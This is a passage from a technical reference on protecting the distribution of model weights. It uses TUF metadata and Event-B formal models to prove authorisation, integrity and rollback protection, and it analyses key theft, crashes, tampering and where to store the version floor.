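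| Snapshot | It matches the version, and any digest, in the timestamp file | Mixed files |
| Snapshot | No targets file has a lower version than before, and none has disappeared | Rollback |
| Targets | It matches the version, and any digest, in the snapshot file | Mixed files |
| All metadata | It expires later than the recorded time (for root, only the newest file matters) | Freeze |
| Model files | Length and digest match the targets file | Altered files; endless downloads |

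The version numbers in this table belong to the metadata. TUF treats the files it delivers as opaque, so version 31 of the targets file may list older weights than version 30. A proof about a TUF client can show that the client's metadata version numbers never decrease. Proving the same about the weights requires an extra assumption about what the signers put in the targets file.

Even the claim about metadata has an exception. The Update Framework's *Security* describes fast-forward attacks, in which an attacker publishes metadata with a hugely inflated version number. Clients that accept it will afterwards reject genuine updates as rollbacks. To recover, the root role replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys, and clients respond by deleting their stored timestamp and snapshot files. Write v for the stored timestamp version, counting a missing file as 0. A correct client can violate v′ ≥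 v but should satisfy

> v′ ≥ v ∨ rotated

where `rotated` means that the client has just accepted a root file replacing one of those keys. A modeller who leaves recovery out can prove the simpler formula, but about a client that a thief with one key might block for good.

Programmers have made mistakes in these checks. In tough, a TUF client from Amazon's cloud division, the snapshot comparison ran only after the client had saved the new timestamp file, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-2888* (2025). The client detected the rollback, but the bad file stayed in its cache. OSV's *CVE-2025-2888* (2025) adds that the next update then failed until someone cleared the cache. A formal model that treats checking and saving as one step would miss this bug, as would a proof of rollback protection alone. For TUF's Go implementation, Cybersecurity Help's *Vulnerability identifier* reports incorrect rollback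 checks for every role except root, which let attackers force clients to install older versions. A VMware post on testing TUF clients includes a less obvious case, in which the stored timestamp file has expired. The client must still use that file for the comparison, or it would lose its record of the minimum acceptable version whenever a timestamp expired.

### Returning to release 7 on purpose

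Suppose that releases 7, 8 and 9 exist, the fleet runs release 9, and 9 proves faulty. Release 8 has the same fault, so the operator wants 7 back. The rule n′ ≥ n forbids it. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, object that earlier rollback protection treats every return to an old state as an attack, although administrators often need one after a bad deployment. The operator could reissue 7's weights as release 10, allow any release above a floor, or require a fresh signed order to return. The corresponding rules for the client are

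```
reissue         n′ ≥ n
floor           n′ ≥ floor
signed order    n′ ≥ n  ∨  (ordered(c, n, n′) ∧ c > last)
```

To reissue the weights, the signers sign (10, M₇), which is release 7's manifest with a new number. The old signatures on (7, M₇) remain useless to an attacker. An attacker who controls the network can keep servers on release 9 by hiding release 10. Once the metadata expires, the servers can tell something is wrong, but they still need another way to get release 10. Once a server has installed release 10, it refuses 8 and 9. A server that still has release 7's files can check them against the manifest instead of downloading 140 GB again. In TUF, the operator gets the same effect by publishing a new targets file that lists the old weights.

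However, the release number no longer indicates the age of the weights. An attacker who deceives the signers or steals enough keys can bring back weights with a known flaw as release 11 without violating n′ ≥ n. A list of digests that clients must never accept again would prevent this, provided the attacker cannot change or hide the list.

With a floor of 7, the operator can tell the servers to install release 7 without any new signatures. But an attacker who controls the hub can also choose among releases 7, 8 and 9, because all three have valid signatures and pass the check. He can even send the faulty release 9 to a server that has already gone back to 7. Raising the floor does not help, because any floor that excludes 9 also excludes 7. The operator needs a separate list of withdrawn releases, or trusted configuration that names the exact release to run. The floor itself must also never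 decrease, so the problem with pairs of states applies to it too.

In the signed-order design, ordered(c, n, n′) means that enough authorised keys signed order number c to move from release n to release n′, and `last` is the highest order number the client has carried out. The order number prevents replay. If an order contained only the instruction "return to release 7", an attacker could save it and use it next year to send servers from release 12 back to 7. The order also has to withdraw releases 8 and 9. After the return, n is 7, so the rule n′ ≥ n would otherwise let the attacker offer release 9 again.

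Burke and colleagues' REBOUND system combines an authorised order with a reissue. When an administrator requests a rollback, a trusted component checks that policy allows it and that nobody has withdrawn the old version. It then records a new version that reuses the old digest and notes where it came from. The list of eligible versions must be fresh. Otherwise, an attacker who controls storage can return an old list with its genuine seal and trick the administrator into choosing a version that has since been withdrawn. REBOUND prevents this by checking the version list, the recovery points and the log against one digest tied to a hardware counter.

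Under REBOUND, an insider with the right to order rollbacks can still abuse it, though the log will record who did. In tests with GitLab's deployment software, REBOUND added less than a second to simple builds and under 5% to the time of complex ones. Its security argument is informal, so anyone who needs a formal proof would have to redo that part.

Reissuing looks like the best default. It needs no exception in the rollback formula, and it blocks the faulty releases without a separate list. In practice, it mainly requires that enough signers be reachable during an incident.

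### Which properties survive which attacker

The answers in the table assume that the TUF client has stored metadata and a correct clock, and that the root and targets roles each require signatures from at least two keys. Every attacker in the table also controls the network.

| What the attacker controls | Authorisation | Integrity | Rollback protection | Noticing a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
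| Network or mirror only | Holds | Holds | Holds | By the expiry date |
| One signing key | Holds | Holds | Holds | Later, if it is the timestamp key |
| A quorum of targets keys, plus the snapshot and timestamp keys | True only as a formula: the attacker chooses the release | Files match the attacker's manifest | Metadata versions do not fall, but old weights can return | Only when the root file expires |
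| The approver | True only as a formula: the release may be harmful | Holds | Metadata versions do not fall, but old weights can return | By the expiry date |
| The serving machine | Fails there | Fails there | Fails there, though hardware may protect the stored floor | Fails there |

The rows about keys mostly follow the analysis by Samuel and colleagues. With the timestamp key alone, an attacker can prolong a freeze until the snapshot, targets or root file expires. With the snapshot key as well, he can combine targets files from different dates, which a publisher can make harmless by listing all of a release's files in one targets file. An attacker with a quorum of targets keys still cannot deliver malicious files without the snapshot and timestamp keys. An attacker with a quorum of root keys can defeat all the protections by appointing new keys for the other roles.

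These results depend on where the keys are stored. *PEP 458*, a proposal to use TUF for Python's package index, relies on attackers having to steal several keys from independent locations. Samuel and colleagues warn that a small organisation may store its keys together, in which case they offer no more protection than one key. They consider requiring both of two keys enough to provide some resilience.

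A dishonest approver is harder to handle because all the formulas can remain true. Hof and Carle (2017), in *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, describe a "hidden version" attack by a package maintainer, who may collude with the archive that distributes the software. The attacker shows a backdoored version 1.2.1 only to the victim, and immediately afterwards gives everyone a clean version 1.3.0. The victim's client receives valid signatures, matching digests and a rising version number. Hof and Carle's defence is a public log that clients check before installing, with a minimum time between releases so that the extra version stands out. To include this defence in a proof, the modeller would need to add the property that every installed pair (n, M) appears in the log. Someone outside the pipeline would still have to read the log and investigate.

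## Writing a model of the pipeline and proving its invariants

To prove authorisation, integrity and rollback protection, a modeller needs both formulas for these properties and a model with events in which people sign releases, withdraw their approval, install weights and raise the floor. The small client below is an example invented for this reference. Two of its proofs fail, and each repair has a drawback.

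### The example in full

Three signers hold the keys a, b and c, and the client installs a release only if at least two of them have signed it.

```
constants   a, b, c      three different keys
            digest(r)    the digest of release r, for r = 1, 2, 3, ...

variables   sigs         pairs (r, k), meaning that key k has signed release r
            installed    the number of the installed release
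            loaded       the digest of the files that the server has loaded
            floor        the lowest release number that the client will accept

initially   sigs = {(1, a), (1, b)},  installed = 1,
            loaded = digest(1),  floor = 1

Sign(k, r)       when (r, k) ∉ sigs
                 then sigs := sigs ∪ {(r, k)}

Withdraw(k, r)   when (r, k) ∈ sigs
                 then sigs := sigs \ {(r, k)}

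Install(r, d)    when |sigs(r)| ≥ 2  and  d = digest(r)  and  r ≥ floor
                 then installed := r,  loaded := d

RaiseFloor(f)    when f > floor
                 then floor := f
```

Here sigs(r) is the set of keys that have signed release r, and the vertical bars give its size. Event-B would write |sigs(r)| as card(sigs[{r}]). The client should satisfy three invariants:

```
authorisation         |sigs(installed)| ≥ 2
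integrity             loaded = digest(installed)
rollback protection   installed ≥ floor
```

Install takes the number r of the release to install and the digest d that the client computed from the files it received. An attacker who controls the hub can make d any value, and the guard d = digest(r) makes the client refuse bad files. If the model dropped d and used `loaded := digest(r)` instead, the integrity invariant would be just as easy to prove, but the model would assume that the right files always arrive.

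Old signatures still pass verification, so the variable `sigs` must represent the current list of approvals. The model assumes that the client sees every change to this list immediately. A real client would need a recent, signed copy with an expiry date, like the ones in TUF's metadata.

The model covers one server, which installs a release in a single step. It uses one of the designs for deliberate rollback, in which the installed number can go down as long as it stays at or above the floor. A stricter client would add the guard r ≥ installed.

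### Fifteen proof obligations

For each event, the modeller has to prove the obligation from the toy client, I(v), G(x, v), Q(x, v, v′) ⊢ I(v′). The initial state has a simpler one:

> K(v′) ⊢ I(v′)

K describes the variables' starting values, so there is no earlier state to make assumptions about. Hoang notes that each invariant can be proved separately. Proving three invariants for the initial state and each of four events therefore gives fifteen obligations.

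| | Authorisation | Integrity | Rollback protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Sign | Holds: signatures are only added | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Withdraw | **Fails** | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Install | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| RaiseFloor | Unaffected | Unaffected | **Fails** |

"Unaffected" means that the event changes none of the variables in the invariant, so the old invariant is also the new one.

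In the initial state, the integrity invariant reduces to digest(1) = digest(1), and rollback protection reduces to 1 ≥ 1. Authorisation becomes |{a, b}| ≥ 2, which is true only if a and b are different keys. Event-B does not assume that constants with different names have different values, so the modeller has to add an axiom stating that the keys are different. Someone also has to check that the real keys are different, and preferably that three different people hold them.

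Event-B also requires formulas to be well defined. Under Hoang's rules, card(E) is well defined only when E is finite. The set of keys that signed a release is finite because there are only three keys.

The proof for Install starts from the three old invariants, the three guards and the effect of the action. The action makes installed′ equal to r and loaded′ equal to d, and leaves `sigs` and `floor` as they were. Putting these values into the three goals gives

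```
|sigs′(installed′)| ≥ 2           becomes   |sigs(r)| ≥ 2
loaded′ = digest(installed′)      becomes   d = digest(r)
installed′ ≥ floor′               becomes   r ≥ floor
```

The right-hand column is the list of guards, so the proof is finished. The proof doesn't rely on the invariants holding before Install, so Install would restore all three even if they were false, for instance after someone had changed the loaded files.

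The proof is this easy because the guards repeat the invariants. The same is true of the most abstract vehicle model by Kobayashi and colleagues. Its only event after initialisation allows any physically possible next position and speed that satisfy the safety condition, and they call the preservation of that condition trivial. In their more detailed models, they then have to show how a controller finds such values. Install likewise still needs the harder proof that a real client performs these checks on the files the server actually loads.

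### Withdrawing a signature from the installed release

Suppose a and b have signed release 8, the client has installed it, and b then withdraws. The obligation for Withdraw requires |{a, b} \ {b}| ≥ 2, but only one signature is left.

The failed proof for the toy client involved a state that the client could never reach, and a stronger invariant solved the problem. This state is reachable, by Sign(a, 8), Sign(b, 8), Install(8, digest(8)) and Withdraw(b, 8). Merz gives a rule that shows why strengthening cannot help here. To prove that J is an invariant, one looks for a formula I such that

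> Init ⇒ I
>
> I ∧ [Next]ᵥ ⇒ I′
>
> I ⇒ J

The first two lines imply that I is true in every reachable state, and the third implies that J is too. No such I exists for the authorisation formula, because that formula is false in a reachable state, so the modeller has to change either the claim or the system.

Abrial (2011), in *An Access Control System*, teaches Event-B with a workplace whose staff have permanent permission to enter certain locations, so revocation never arises. Butler's *Mastering System Analysis and Design through Abstraction and Refinement* models a similar building in which an administrator can revoke permissions. Its invariant is that a user may be in a room only if authorised for every activity that takes place there. With revocation, the modeller has to decide what happens to people already inside. The same question arises when approval is revoked for a release of model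 weights already in service.

One repair is the weaker claim about approval at installation. The modeller adds a variable `approvers`, initially {a, b}, and makes Install set it to sigs(r). The new invariant is

> |approvers| ≥ 2

Withdraw does not change `approvers`, so the proof succeeds. But the invariant treats approval as a recorded decision made at a particular time, and does not cover what happens afterwards. All three signers could withdraw from release 8, and the server could keep running it for years without violating the invariant.

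The new formula also says less than its name suggests. A client that set `approvers` to {a, b} at every installation, without looking at any signatures, would satisfy it too. A reviewer therefore has to read the action of Install as well as the invariant. Alternatively, the modeller can add a variable `ever`, which collects every signature ever made, and prove that

> approvers ⊆ ever(installed)

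For Install, this requires sigs(r) ⊆ ever(r). None of the invariants so far implies this, so the modeller has to add sigs ⊆ ever as another invariant. Sign preserves it because it adds the new pair to both sets, and Withdraw does because it removes a pair only from sigs. Merz mentions that the B method, Event-B's predecessor, requires modellers to document such helper invariants with the model.

A second repair keeps the original claim and makes Withdraw take the release out of service in the same step. Two published models handle changing permissions this way. *Formal Verification of Access Control Model for My Health Record System* (Rivera, 2020) models Australia's national health records, where patients can revoke a healthcare provider's access. The revocation event puts the provider on a revoked list and deletes its access rights together, so no state exists in which a revoked provider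 still has access. In *Towards Integrated Modelling of Dynamic Access Control with UML and Event-B* (Vistbakka and Troubitsyna, 2018), employees submit work reports for approval. Submitting a report changes its status and limits the employee to read access in one step.

Modelling a withdrawal as a single event that changes both the permission and the access works if one program controls both. But a model server learns of a withdrawal only when a message arrives, and the single event leaves out this delay, when the original claim is false. The server must also switch to another release that has two signatures and an acceptable number, or stop serving if there is none.

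The modeller could also forbid Withdraw for the installed release. The proof would then succeed, but a signer who found a flaw in the running weights could no longer withdraw approval of them. Signers would also need to know what every server is running. For most pipelines, it seems best to prove that a release was approved when it was installed, and to set a separate deadline by which servers must stop using a withdrawn release.

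### Raising the floor above the installed release

Now suppose that release 8 is installed, the floor is 7, and the operator raises it to 9. The third invariant then says 8 ≥ 9. Written for any new floor f, the obligation is

> installed ≥ floor, f > floor ⊢ installed ≥ f

Both hypotheses compare something with the old floor, and neither compares the installed number with f.

The formula that cannot be proved is also the guard that is missing. Kobayashi and colleagues found the condition for switching between their vehicle's two controllers in much the same way, by attempting the proof. The repaired event is

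```
RaiseFloor(f)    when f > floor  and  f ≤ installed
                 then floor := f
```

and its proof is immediate, because the goal is now one of the guards.

With this guard, the operator can no longer use the floor to force a release out of service. If release 8 has a serious flaw, the client has to install release 9 before the floor can rise to 9. After the install but before the floor rises, an attacker who controls the hub can offer release 8 again, and Install will accept it. Making Install set the floor to r closes this gap, but it also prevents the operator from deliberately returning to an older release number.

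The guard becomes a bigger problem if many servers share one floor, because the floor can then be no higher than the lowest release number installed on any of them. A single server left switched off on release 8 keeps the floor at 8 for the whole fleet, and an attacker could do the same by freezing one server. Giving each server its own floor avoids this, but new servers then need a trusted initial floor.

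The other repair leaves RaiseFloor unchanged and weakens the claim to "the release number was at or above the floor when the client installed it". An outdated release can then stay in service after the floor has risen. This seems enough if the floor exists to stop attackers from bringing back old releases, since any release they bring back has to go through Install. If the operator wants to use the floor to retire flawed weights, neither repair is enough, and the servers again need a deadline.

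### One stolen key and two stolen keys

The authorisation invariant counts keys, and a thief can sign with a key as well as its owner can. Let S be the set of keys that signed a release when the client installed it, and T the set of stolen keys. Assume that an owner whose key is not in T signs a release only after approving it. If at most one key has been stolen, then

> |S \ T| ≥ |S| − |T| ≥ 2 − 1 = 1

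and at least one signer approved the release. A thief with one key cannot get his own weights installed unless he deceives one of the other two signers.

This is weaker than saying two people approved the release, because one of the two signatures may be the thief's. The pipeline would have to require all three signatures to guarantee two genuine approvals after one theft, but then losing one key would block every new release.

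In general, suppose there are n keys, the client requires t signatures, and up to s keys may be stolen or lost. Thieves cannot succeed alone if t ≥ s + 1, and the remaining owners can still publish a release if t ≤ n − s. Both conditions can be met only if

> n ≥ 2s + 1

For s = 1, this gives three keys and a threshold of two, the smallest arrangement that tolerates either one theft or one loss. Tolerating two thefts or two losses would require five keys and a threshold of three.

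To include theft in the model, the modeller can add an event Steal(k) whose guard allows it only while T is empty. The guard expresses the assumption that the signers store their keys separately. Nothing in the real world enforces the guard, so the modeller should state the assumption next to the theorem.

A thief with keys a and b can get his own weights installed in three events. He signs release 12, which contains those weights, using Sign(a, 12) and Sign(b, 12), and the client then performs Install(12, digest(12)). Every guard is true, and all three invariants still hold afterwards. The loaded digest matches because digest(12) is the digest of the thief's files. If the client also raises its floor to 12, it will refuse the genuine releases 9, 10 and 11.

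The example gives every release number a single digest, so it cannot show an error that arises when two manifests share a number. Suppose that b has signed the genuine release 9, and a thief uses key a to sign a different manifest that is also numbered 9. A client that counts signatures by number alone would find two and might install the thief's files. It has to count the signatures on each pair of number and manifest, and the argument about stolen keys then applies to each pair.

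### What a search over three releases covers

A model checker restricted to releases 1, 2 and 3 finds both failures in the original model after one step. From the initial state, Withdraw(a, 1) leaves the installed release with one signature, and RaiseFloor(2) puts the floor above that release. The search can find the second failure without releases 8 and 9 because releases 1 and 2 show the same mistake.

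Suppose the modeller then makes the first repair to each event, adding `approvers` and the guard on RaiseFloor, but not `ever`. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible values of `sigs`, since each of three keys may or may not have signed each of three releases. There are six ways to choose an installed release and a floor no higher than it, and four sets of at least two approvers. The installed release determines the loaded digest, so there are 512 × 6 × 4 = 12,288 states, and the client can reach all of them.

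| Releases in the model | Reachable states |
|---|---|
| 3 | 12,288 |
| 4 | 163,840 |
| 5 | 1,966,080 |
| 10 | about 236 billion |

Treating interchangeable parts as the same reduces the number of states less here than in Merz's example, where the clients were interchangeable with each other, as were the resources. Here the three signers are interchangeable, which reduces the number of states by a factor of at most six. The releases are not interchangeable because the guards compare release numbers.

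The proof for Install must cover every release number, so attempting it can expose bugs that a search over a few releases misses. Suppose a programmer stores release numbers as text, so the client compares them alphabetically. "9" then comes after "10", and a client with a floor of 10 accepts release 9. A search over three releases finds nothing wrong, since alphabetical and numerical order agree from 1 to 9. A proof attempt fails, because r can come after the floor alphabetically without satisfying r ≥ floor. The proof attempt catches the bug only if the model includes how the client compares release numbers. The example model uses r ≥ floor directly, so its proof does not rule out this bug in the code.

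Searching with a model checker is a better way to check that the client can do anything useful. Hoang's obligation for freedom from deadlock requires at least one event to be possible in every state. The example satisfies this trivially because, for any key and release, either the signature is missing and Sign is possible, or it is present and Withdraw is possible. This would still be true if a mistake in Install's guard made that event impossible. Merz's check for events that never happen would reveal the mistake, because the model checker would find no way to install release 3.

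The two methods can also work together. Sayar and colleagues use ProB, an animator and model checker for Event-B that can search for counterexamples to failed proof obligations. Such a counterexample may start in a state that the system never reaches, so the modeller still has to work out whether to change the model or only the invariant.

### What published Event-B models have proved

The published work closest to this example concerns access control and general security properties, not model weights. Its proofs vary a lot in size, and the number of proof obligations is a poor measure of what someone has proved.

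Sayar and colleagues' model of integrity has 12 proof obligations, of which Rodin proved 10 automatically. Their model of authenticity has 13, of which Rodin proved 11 automatically. The three invariants they print from the integrity model only specify the types of variables, for example that a variable is either true or false, and do not include the property that an asset stays unaltered. They also use ProB to step through an attack in which an attacker asks to modify an asset, an administrator refuses, and the attacker cannot repeat the request. This animation is a useful check of one scenario, but they overstate the result by calling it proof that the model is secure against the attack.

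Rivera's health-record model is much larger, with an abstract machine and three refinements. Rodin automatically proved 406 of its 525 proof obligations, about 77%. He attributes this high share partly to his modelling style. To make the formulas easier to prove automatically, he added variables whose values could be derived from others.

The invariants in this model do express the access rules, such as which providers may see a record that the patient has marked as restricted. However, one rule in Rivera's English list wrongly describes the permissions of restricted providers as a subset of those of general providers. Restricted providers can see everything that general ones can and more, and the invariant has this relation the right way round. Rodin checks only the formulas, so someone has to compare them with the English by hand. Rivera also leaves out the emergency procedure through which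 staff can bypass a patient's settings. A model of a pipeline with an emergency route for installing weights would need either the same caveat or an extra event for that route.

*Runtime Verification of Linux Kernel Security Module* (Efremov and Shchepetkov, 2020) describes a model of the security policy of Astra Linux, a certified Russian operating system. The policy is about 300 pages of text and mathematics. The Event-B version has 65 variables, 80 events and 260 invariants, which makes 20,800 pairs of an event and an invariant, though most events presumably don't affect most invariants. The work took four years, during which the team found and corrected a number of problems in the policy.

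One of the policy's invariants closely resembles the rule about the floor. Every process and file has an integrity level, and a process s with write access to a file e must satisfy

> EntityInt(e) ≤ SubjectInt(s)

meaning that the file's level is no higher than the process's. Raising the level of a file while a less trusted process has it open for writing would break this invariant, just as raising the floor to 9 does when release 8 is installed. An event that changes levels therefore needs a guard, or it has to end the process's access in the same step.

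*Specifying Access Control in Event-B (Abstract)* suggests another way to organise such a model. The modeller describes the insecure system and the authorisation rules separately, then combines them. For the example, the insecure system would be a client that installs whatever it receives, and the rules would supply the guards of Install. To prove a property of a sequence of states, the modeller writes a small abstract model that has the property and shows that the combined system refines it. To prove that the release number never falls, the modeller could start from a model with one variable, the release number, and one event, which replaces it with a number at least as high. The modeller would then have to show that the full client refines this model, but would not need a history variable.

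## Refining the model to cover downloads, crashes and many servers

The small client installs a release in one step, but a real client takes many, and its machine can crash between any two of them. The model below covers these steps and refines the repaired small client, in which Install records the approvers and RaiseFloor has the guard f ≤ installed.

### The detailed client

Large models usually come as shards, separate files that each hold part of the weights. The detailed client downloads each file, checks its digest and then changes a pointer, a small record on disk that names the release the model server will load.

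```
variables   sigs, approvers, floor    as in the small model
            disk(r, p)   the bytes on disk for file p of release r
            checked      pairs (r, p) for files that passed the digest check
            active       the release number in the pointer
            running      the release number that the server last loaded
            memory       the files that the server has loaded, or none

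Fetch(r, p, b)   when (r, p) ∉ checked
                 then disk(r, p) := b

Check(r, p)      when H(disk(r, p)) = M(r)(p)
                 then checked := checked ∪ {(r, p)}

Switch(r)        when (r, p) ∈ checked for every file p in M(r)
                 then active := r

Load             when (active, p) ∈ checked for every file p in M(active)
                 and  |sigs(active)| ≥ 2  and  active ≥ floor
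                 then running := active,  memory := disk(active),
                      approvers := sigs(active)

RaiseFloor(f)    when memory ≠ none  and  floor < f ≤ running
                 then floor := f

Crash            then memory := none,  checked := ∅
```

Here M(r) is the signed manifest of release r, and disk(active) is the active release's files on disk. Sign and Withdraw are unchanged. Fetch gets its bytes b from the hub, so an attacker may choose them. A crash clears the server's memory and the client's record of which files it has checked, but the files, the pointer and the floor survive. *Taming x86-TSO Persistency (Extended Version)* (2020) divides the state in the same way, with each crash resetting the program and the volatile memory but not the non-volatile memory.

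Load, rather than Switch, corresponds to Install in the small model because that model's `loaded` describes the files in the server's memory. The client commits to a release at Switch, but just after Switch(9) the memory still holds release 8.

### The gluing invariant and the refinement obligations

The gluing invariant J has two clauses, besides saying that the variables with the same name in both models are equal:

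```
memory clause   memory ≠ none     ⇒  installed = running
                                     and  loaded = root(memory)
disk clause     (r, p) ∈ checked  ⇒  H(disk(r, p)) = M(r)(p)
```

To compute root(F), the client hashes each file in F, lists the hashes in a manifest and hashes the manifest. The constant digest(r) is now also a root digest, the hash of the signed manifest M(r).

Culnane and Schneider (2018), in *A Peered Bulletin Board for Robust Use in Verifiable Voting Systems*, write out the Event-B obligations for refinement. Let v be the small model's variables and w the detailed model's. G₀ and Q₀ are the guard and action of the small event, and G₁ and Q₁ those of the detailed event. Leaving out the events' parameters, the obligations are

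> Guard strengthening: I(v), J(v, w), G₁(w) ⊢ G₀(v)
>
> Simulation: I(v), J(v, w), G₁(w), Q₁(w, w′) ⊢ ∃ v′: Q₀(v, v′) ∧ J(v′, w′)
>
> New event: I(v), J(v, w), G₁(w), Q₁(w, w′) ⊢ J(v, w′)

Guard strengthening and simulation apply to Load and RaiseFloor. The new-event obligation applies to Fetch, Check, Switch and Crash, which leave the small model's state unchanged.

For Load, guard strengthening requires that the three guards of Install hold whenever Load is enabled. Load already has two of them as its own guards, |sigs(active)| ≥ 2 and active ≥ floor. The third is d = digest(r), where d is root(disk(active)). Every file of the active release is in `checked`, so by the disk clause each one has the digest that the manifest lists. Hashing the files therefore reproduces the signed manifest, and the root digests agree. Simulation follows because Load puts into `running` and `memory` exactly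 what Install records in `installed` and `loaded`.

For RaiseFloor, the memory clause gives installed = running, so f ≤ running implies f ≤ installed. The new events preserve J. Fetch can't overwrite a checked file, Check adds only files with the right digest, and Switch changes only the pointer, which doesn't appear in J. After Crash, both clauses are true because the memory and the set `checked` are empty.

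The proof requires Load to check the approvals itself. If the client counted signatures only at Switch, signer b could withdraw before the server loaded the release, and guard strengthening would fail. Load must also repeat the check at every restart. In KServe, as Kliukovkin notes, the client does not run again when only the model server's container restarts, so the server reuses the files without a new check. For a proof about KServe, either the server must run these checks at start-up or the claim must be weakened to cover only the first load.

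### When equal digests mean equal files

So far the proof only compares digests. To conclude that the server has loaded the bytes that the signers hashed, the modeller needs the assumption that no two different files share a digest. The obvious axiom is

> ∀ x, y: H(x) = H(y) ⇒ x = y

Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, warn against the axiom that different files always have different digests. The axiom is false, because some different files must share a digest. A model that combines it with an unlimited supply of files and fixed-length digests is inconsistent, so anything can be proved in it, including 0 = 1. The software may not warn of this, and Jaeger and Hardin show two contradictory specifications in the B method for which most tools would report that every obligation has a proof.

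A safer axiom covers only the files that somebody actually produces while the system runs:

> ∀ x, y ∈ Files: H(x) = H(y) ⇒ x = y

This can be true, as long as the modeller does not also declare that `Files` contains every possible string of bytes.

### A crash between release 8 and release 9

Suppose the server runs release 8, the floor is 8, and the client has downloaded and checked release 9. The operator wants to run 9 and raise the floor to 9. The client has to change two records on disk, the pointer and the floor, and the machine may crash between the changes.

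If the pointer changes first, the events are Switch(9), Load and RaiseFloor(9). A crash before RaiseFloor leaves the pointer at 9 and the floor at 8. After the restart, the client checks release 9's files again and the server loads them. The client accepts release 8 until the floor rises, so an attacker who controls the hub has a little longer to offer it. But the pointer is not below the floor (9 ≥ 8), every invariant holds, and this order refines the small model.

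If the floor rises first, guard strengthening for RaiseFloor requires 9 ≤ installed while release 8 is installed. This obligation is false, so the refinement fails. A crash at this point leaves the pointer at 8 and the floor at 9. The client must then refuse release 8, which it was running before the crash, and the server stays down until the client can switch to 9. If the floor rose before release 9 had finished downloading, an attacker can keep the server down by blocking the hub. A programmer might skip the floor check on restarts to avoid this, which would break rollback protection.

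Raising the floor first does refine the other repair of the small client, which requires only that a release be at or above the floor when the client installs it. An operator who prefers an outage to a brief chance of rollback could reasonably raise the floor first.

The client could also write both numbers in one indivisible step. *Abstraction for Crash-Resilient Objects (Extended Version)* (2021) specifies a "durable pair" whose two values reach permanent storage together. It also describes an implementation in which an odd version number marks an unfinished write, which the recovery procedure completes after a crash. To use such a pair here, the client would have to stop the old server first, and the small model would need a single event that installs a release and raises the floor.

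Writes may reach the disk in a different order from the one in the program. According to *Rollbaccine*, a write is certain to survive a crash only if it carries a persistence flag, which file systems add when a program asks for a flush. The example model assumes that every change to the pointer is permanent immediately. If a real client did not flush the pointer, the server could load release 9 and the floor could rise to 9 while the pointer on disk still referred to release 8. A crash would then leave the client in the same state as if it had raised the floor first.

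*SquirrelFS* (2024) states the general rule for file systems as an ordering of writes. For example, a data block must be initialised before any file points to it. The client must therefore flush the weight files before the pointer, and the pointer before the floor.

### What remains unproved about progress

The obligations would still hold if the client never loaded anything, as with any refinement of this kind. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (2021) notes that forward simulation, the step-by-step proof method above, does not preserve liveness.

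A proof of progress could use the number of unchecked files as its decreasing quantity. Check lowers this number, but Fetch leaves it unchanged, so a hub that keeps sending bad bytes can keep the client busy forever. Crash raises it again. At the speeds Kliukovkin measured, rehashing 140 GB takes about 20 minutes, so a machine that crashed every 15 minutes would never reach Load. In his tests, KServe's client exceeded its memory limit on the 140 GB model, and the system kept killing it until he raised the limit fourfold.

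The proof therefore needs three assumptions: the hub eventually delivers the right bytes for each file, the machine eventually stays up long enough, and enough signers leave their approvals in place. Culnane and Schneider also treat liveness separately. They prove by refinement that a public election bulletin board run by several servers behaves like a single ideal board, even if an attacker controls the network and fewer than a third of the servers. For liveness, they add assumptions about which servers are online and can communicate.

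### Changing a file between the check and the load

Now let another process on the same machine write to the disk at any time:

```
Tamper(r, p, b)   then disk(r, p) := b
```

In KServe, the tampering could come from a malicious container in the same pod or, as Kliukovkin points out, from an operator with permission to run commands there. The small model has no event that matches Tamper, so Tamper must preserve J. It does not, because it can replace a checked file with one that has a different digest, which violates the disk clause.

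Dropping the disk clause would let Tamper satisfy its obligation, but guard strengthening for Load would then fail, because nothing would imply d = digest(r). No other gluing invariant can make the proof work, so the system itself has to change. After the client has checked all of release 9, the events Switch(9), Tamper and Load put the attacker's bytes into memory, and the small model never reaches a state with such files loaded.

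One repair is to forbid writes after the check by adding the guard (r, p) ∉ checked to Tamper. The operating system has to enforce this ban against every process. Kliukovkin's design gives the model server a read-only view of the files, but another container may still be able to write to them, and he says the read-only view mitigates the problem without eliminating it. The repair adds almost no run-time overhead, but the theorem then depends on permissions that someone has to audit.

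The server could instead hash the files that it has just read. If F stands for those files, the new event is

```
Load(F)   when root(F) = digest(active)
          and  |sigs(active)| ≥ 2  and  active ≥ floor
          then running := active,  memory := F,
               approvers := sigs(active)
```

Guard strengthening is now immediate, and the proof no longer needs the disk clause, so Tamper needs no restrictions. The implementation must hash the same copy that it will use, in memory that other processes can't write to. If it hashes a file and then reads it again, the file could change between the two reads. The same can happen if the server maps the file into memory, because the operating system may fetch parts of it from disk later. The server must also hash the files at every start, which may add a noticeable delay when they come from a fast local disk.

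A hash tree spreads out the work of hashing a file by checking each block when the server reads it. The tree combines the blocks' digests in pairs or larger groups until one root digest remains, which the server must get from a trusted source. The tree must be read-only. *Rollbaccine* also checks every read against a hash tree, but it accepts writes from programs on the machine it protects and updates the hashes to match, so it would accept Tamper. Rehashing the files every hour would detect tampering, but the server could run the attacker's weights for up to an hour, so the integrity invariant would still be false.

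Hashing at load time seems best where the server's code allows it, because it gives the simplest proof and depends on the fewest other programs. But the server must not answer requests before the comparison finishes. Jaeger and Hardin give the example of an airlock with the invariant that its two doors are never both open. In the B method, an invariant has to hold only between operations, so a valid refinement may open both doors during an operation and close one before the end. Similarly, a refinement of Load could answer requests while still hashing the last shard and count as correct. To prevent this, the modeller should make answering a request a separate event that can occur only after the files are loaded and verified.

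### Where to keep the floor

The proofs so far assume that the floor survives a crash and never falls. A disk doesn't guarantee this, because someone who controls the storage can shut the machine down and restore last month's copy. The old pointer, floor, weight files and signatures are all consistent with each other, and hashes on the disk don't help because the attacker restores them too. The client treats this as an ordinary restart, and if last month's floor was 5, it will accept release 5.

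Trusted execution environments, which use hardware to isolate a program from the rest of the machine, don't solve the problem either. Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026) point out in *MammothDP* that these environments protect confidentiality and execution but don't guarantee that stored state is current. A fresh serving container faces the same problem even without an attacker, because it has no earlier floor.

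The floor therefore has to come from somewhere the attacker can't restore.

| Source of the floor | What a fresh container sees | What one has to trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
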